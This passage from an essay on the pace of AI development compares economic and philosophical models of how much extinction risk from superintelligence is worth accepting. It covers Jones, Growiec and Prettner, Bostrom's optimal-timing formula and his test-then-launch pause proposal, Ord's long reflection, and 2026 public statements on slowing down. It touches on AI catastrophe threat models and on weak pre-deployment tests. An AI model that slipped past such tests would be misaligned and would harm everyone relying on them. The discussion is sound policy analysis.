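His example also shows how relinquishment can fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. If one country keeps such a promise and another breaks it, the first gives up the benefits and still faces the danger.

### Economists and the acceptable risk

Several researchers have calculated how much risk would be worth taking. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop it at any time, keeping the wealth but growing no further. Each extra year raises everybody's later consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Continuing is therefore worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones assumes that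 it is worth six times as much today, so running the AI would be worthwhile at first.

That ratio rises as people get richer, at a speed that depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value for them. Let $c$ be consumption as a multiple of today's. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility (logarithmic utility), a year of life is worth $6 + \ln c$ years of consumption. The ratio then reaches ten when people are about 55 times richer, which takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction is 33 per cent. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), a year of life is worth $7c - 1$ years of consumption. The ratio then reaches ten when people are only 57 per cent richer, which takes four and a half years, by which time the chance of extinction is about 4 per cent. The two societies agree about the machine and differ only on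 how much a rich person gains by becoming much richer.

Jones finds that if AI greatly reduces mortality, the answer changes and even the more cautious society should accept large risks. Extra years of life are the same kind of benefit as the years extinction would take away, and people don't tire of them as they might of more possessions. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, also includes growth that would happen without AI. This weakens the case for accepting high risks, because a society that stops AI no longer gives up all growth.

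Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what is the highest chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for growth of 30 per cent a year instead of 1.75 per cent. The planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the figure falls to 0.28 per cent, and with 2 it is about one in 87,000.

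The answer falls so steeply because utility has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. At 1.5, someone who consumes $C$ times the bare minimum for survival has a utility of

$$u(C) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}\right)$$

This can never reach 2, however rich people become. Working backwards from Growiec and Prettner's results shows that people today must consume about 47,000 times the minimum, so their utility is already 99.5 per cent of the ceiling and growth can add almost nothing. That seems wrong, since it implies that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If people consume 50 times the minimum instead, the same calculation gives an acceptable risk of almost 9 per cent. This is still below many experts' estimates of the danger, but about thirty times the published figure.

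Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of all consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a simpler calculation and gets a lower figure. If avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and the risk is spread over twenty years, spending 5 per cent of national income a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he models, at least 1 per cent is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. So the economists disagree about whether to proceed but agree that people should spend far more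 on safety, which they can do without first judging whether the Singularity would be good or bad.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom counts years of life instead of wealth. In Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares humanity to a patient deciding on a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if everyone's risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching a superintelligence has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

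$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{that is, when } x < 97\%$$

If the machine gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

A risk below 97 per cent isn't a reason to launch immediately, because waiting might make the machine safer. Let $m_0$ be the present yearly risk of death (1/40), $m_1$ the risk after a success (1/1,400), and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies that people should launch once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

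$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, $r$ is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. Another year would then remove about two percentage points of risk, but one person in forty would die during that year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a delay of 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, the delay is 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If safety work achieves nothing, the delay is zero. As in Arrow and Fisher's work, people should wait only while waiting improves their prospects.

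These results depend on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the 97 per cent limit falls to 44 per cent. The table compares the results with the economists'.

| Model | What success brings | Assumption | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth | Logarithmic utility | 33% over 40 years |
| Jones | 10% growth | Risk aversion of 2 | 4% over 4.5 years |
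| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | Logarithmic utility | 45% at once |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | Risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% at once |
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life | No discounting | 97% at once |
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life | 3% discount rate | 44% at once |

Bostrom's most important assumption is that only people alive now count. A ten-year delay may take away a 75-year-old woman's only chance of a cure, but it is a very small loss for the species. Growiec and Prettner think that humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if natural hazards were the only threat, and that nuclear and biological weapons might reduce this by a factor of ten or a hundred. Bostrom himself says that earlier work from the standpoint of future generations, including his own, can justify very long delays if they make extinction less likely.

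In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed, even though the calculation leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems. Someone replied that the interests of existing people, though not the whole of ethics, could be part of a sensible view and were worth examining separately. That is reasonable, provided readers don't treat the 97 per cent figure as advice.

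None of the three models includes outcomes that nobody has conceived. In each, the machine either delivers growth or long life, or it kills people, and death counts as zero. Suppose we add to Bostrom's first calculation a 10 per cent chance of something unforeseen, in which people live for 1,400 years and each year is ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good. Launching would then lower the expected value of people's lives even if the risk of extinction were zero. If the unforeseen years were ten times as good as ordinary ones, launching would be worthwhile at any risk of extinction. The models show which assumptions matter for the outcomes they include, but their precise percentages can give the false impression that no outcomes are missing.

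### A long reflection, and decisions that come too soon for it

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then take as long as it needs to work out what future to aim for. He and William MacAskill call this period the long reflection. People could go on disagreeing and living their lives, provided nobody took an irreversible step such as settling other stars under a single set of values. A thousand years of argument is only a millionth of the next billion years, so the delay would be worthwhile even if it improved the final choice only slightly.

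Ord's proposal to secure safety first and then reflect on values is attractive because it keeps options open while people don't know what is good. Robin Hanson objects that only something like a world government could stop everyone from taking irreversible steps, and that such a government might itself become impossible to remove. A society that spent centuries discussing its values under one authority might also end up agreeing because dissent had become uncomfortable. If only a superintelligence can provide safety, people also have to make the most dangerous irreversible choice before the reflection begins.

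Some people hope to defer the hard questions by building a superintelligence that shares our aims and leaving the rest to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this won't work for every question. Research would speed up, but human thought and parliamentary procedures would not keep pace. If a century of progress were compressed into a decade, the effect would be much as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Had the century after 1925 been compressed this way, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

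Some of the resulting problems, such as new weapons, could arrive before any superintelligence that people can trust. Others can be solved only in advance. Rival governments may agree to share power while each fears the other will win, but the winner has little reason to agree afterwards. People can also set a precedent without deciding to. If companies own and sell digital minds for ten years before anyone asks whether those minds have rights, the owners will resist a change. If we put such decisions off until we know more, someone else may make them. The paper therefore recommends starting now on slow work such as designing institutions and spreading control over computer chips among several countries. Most of this work would be useful whether the Singularity turned out well or badly, although any of it might have side effects nobody has considered.

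### The argument over pace in 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide. Bostrom points out that they still seem to favour building a superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. So they also want to wait and learn, but disagree with him about how long to wait and at what stage.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until a superintelligence is nearly ready, then pause for some months or a few years before putting it to general use. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, because researchers could study and test the actual machine. In one of his models, a machine fails each test with a probability equal to its chance of causing catastrophe, and people launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. He warns that the tests are weak, since a machine with a 20 per cent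 chance of killing everyone would pass each one four times out of five.

He also lists ways in which an earlier pause could do harm. People might find it pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to secret military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so progress would be explosive once the pause ended. These are serious objections to a badly designed ban, but his own plan has a similar weakness. It requires companies to stop when they are closest to the prize, and he says the leading company is probably only a few months ahead. A company with a three-month lead would lose it long before finishing two years of tests.

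In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and fears that an AI disaster will kill him before he is 65. Under Bostrom's simplest calculation, if Häggström has 25 years left, he would gain from a launch with up to a 98 per cent chance of killing him. Häggström is one of the existing people whose interests the model is meant to serve, and he rejects it. Bostrom partly allows for this, since he notes that people may also care about their grandchildren or future generations.

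Häggström made the same complaint about *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In it, he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

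Others rejected a general slowdown. According to CBS News, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. A company that delays a model on its own may learn something about that model, but if its competitors carry on, the delay gives everyone else little extra time to prepare.
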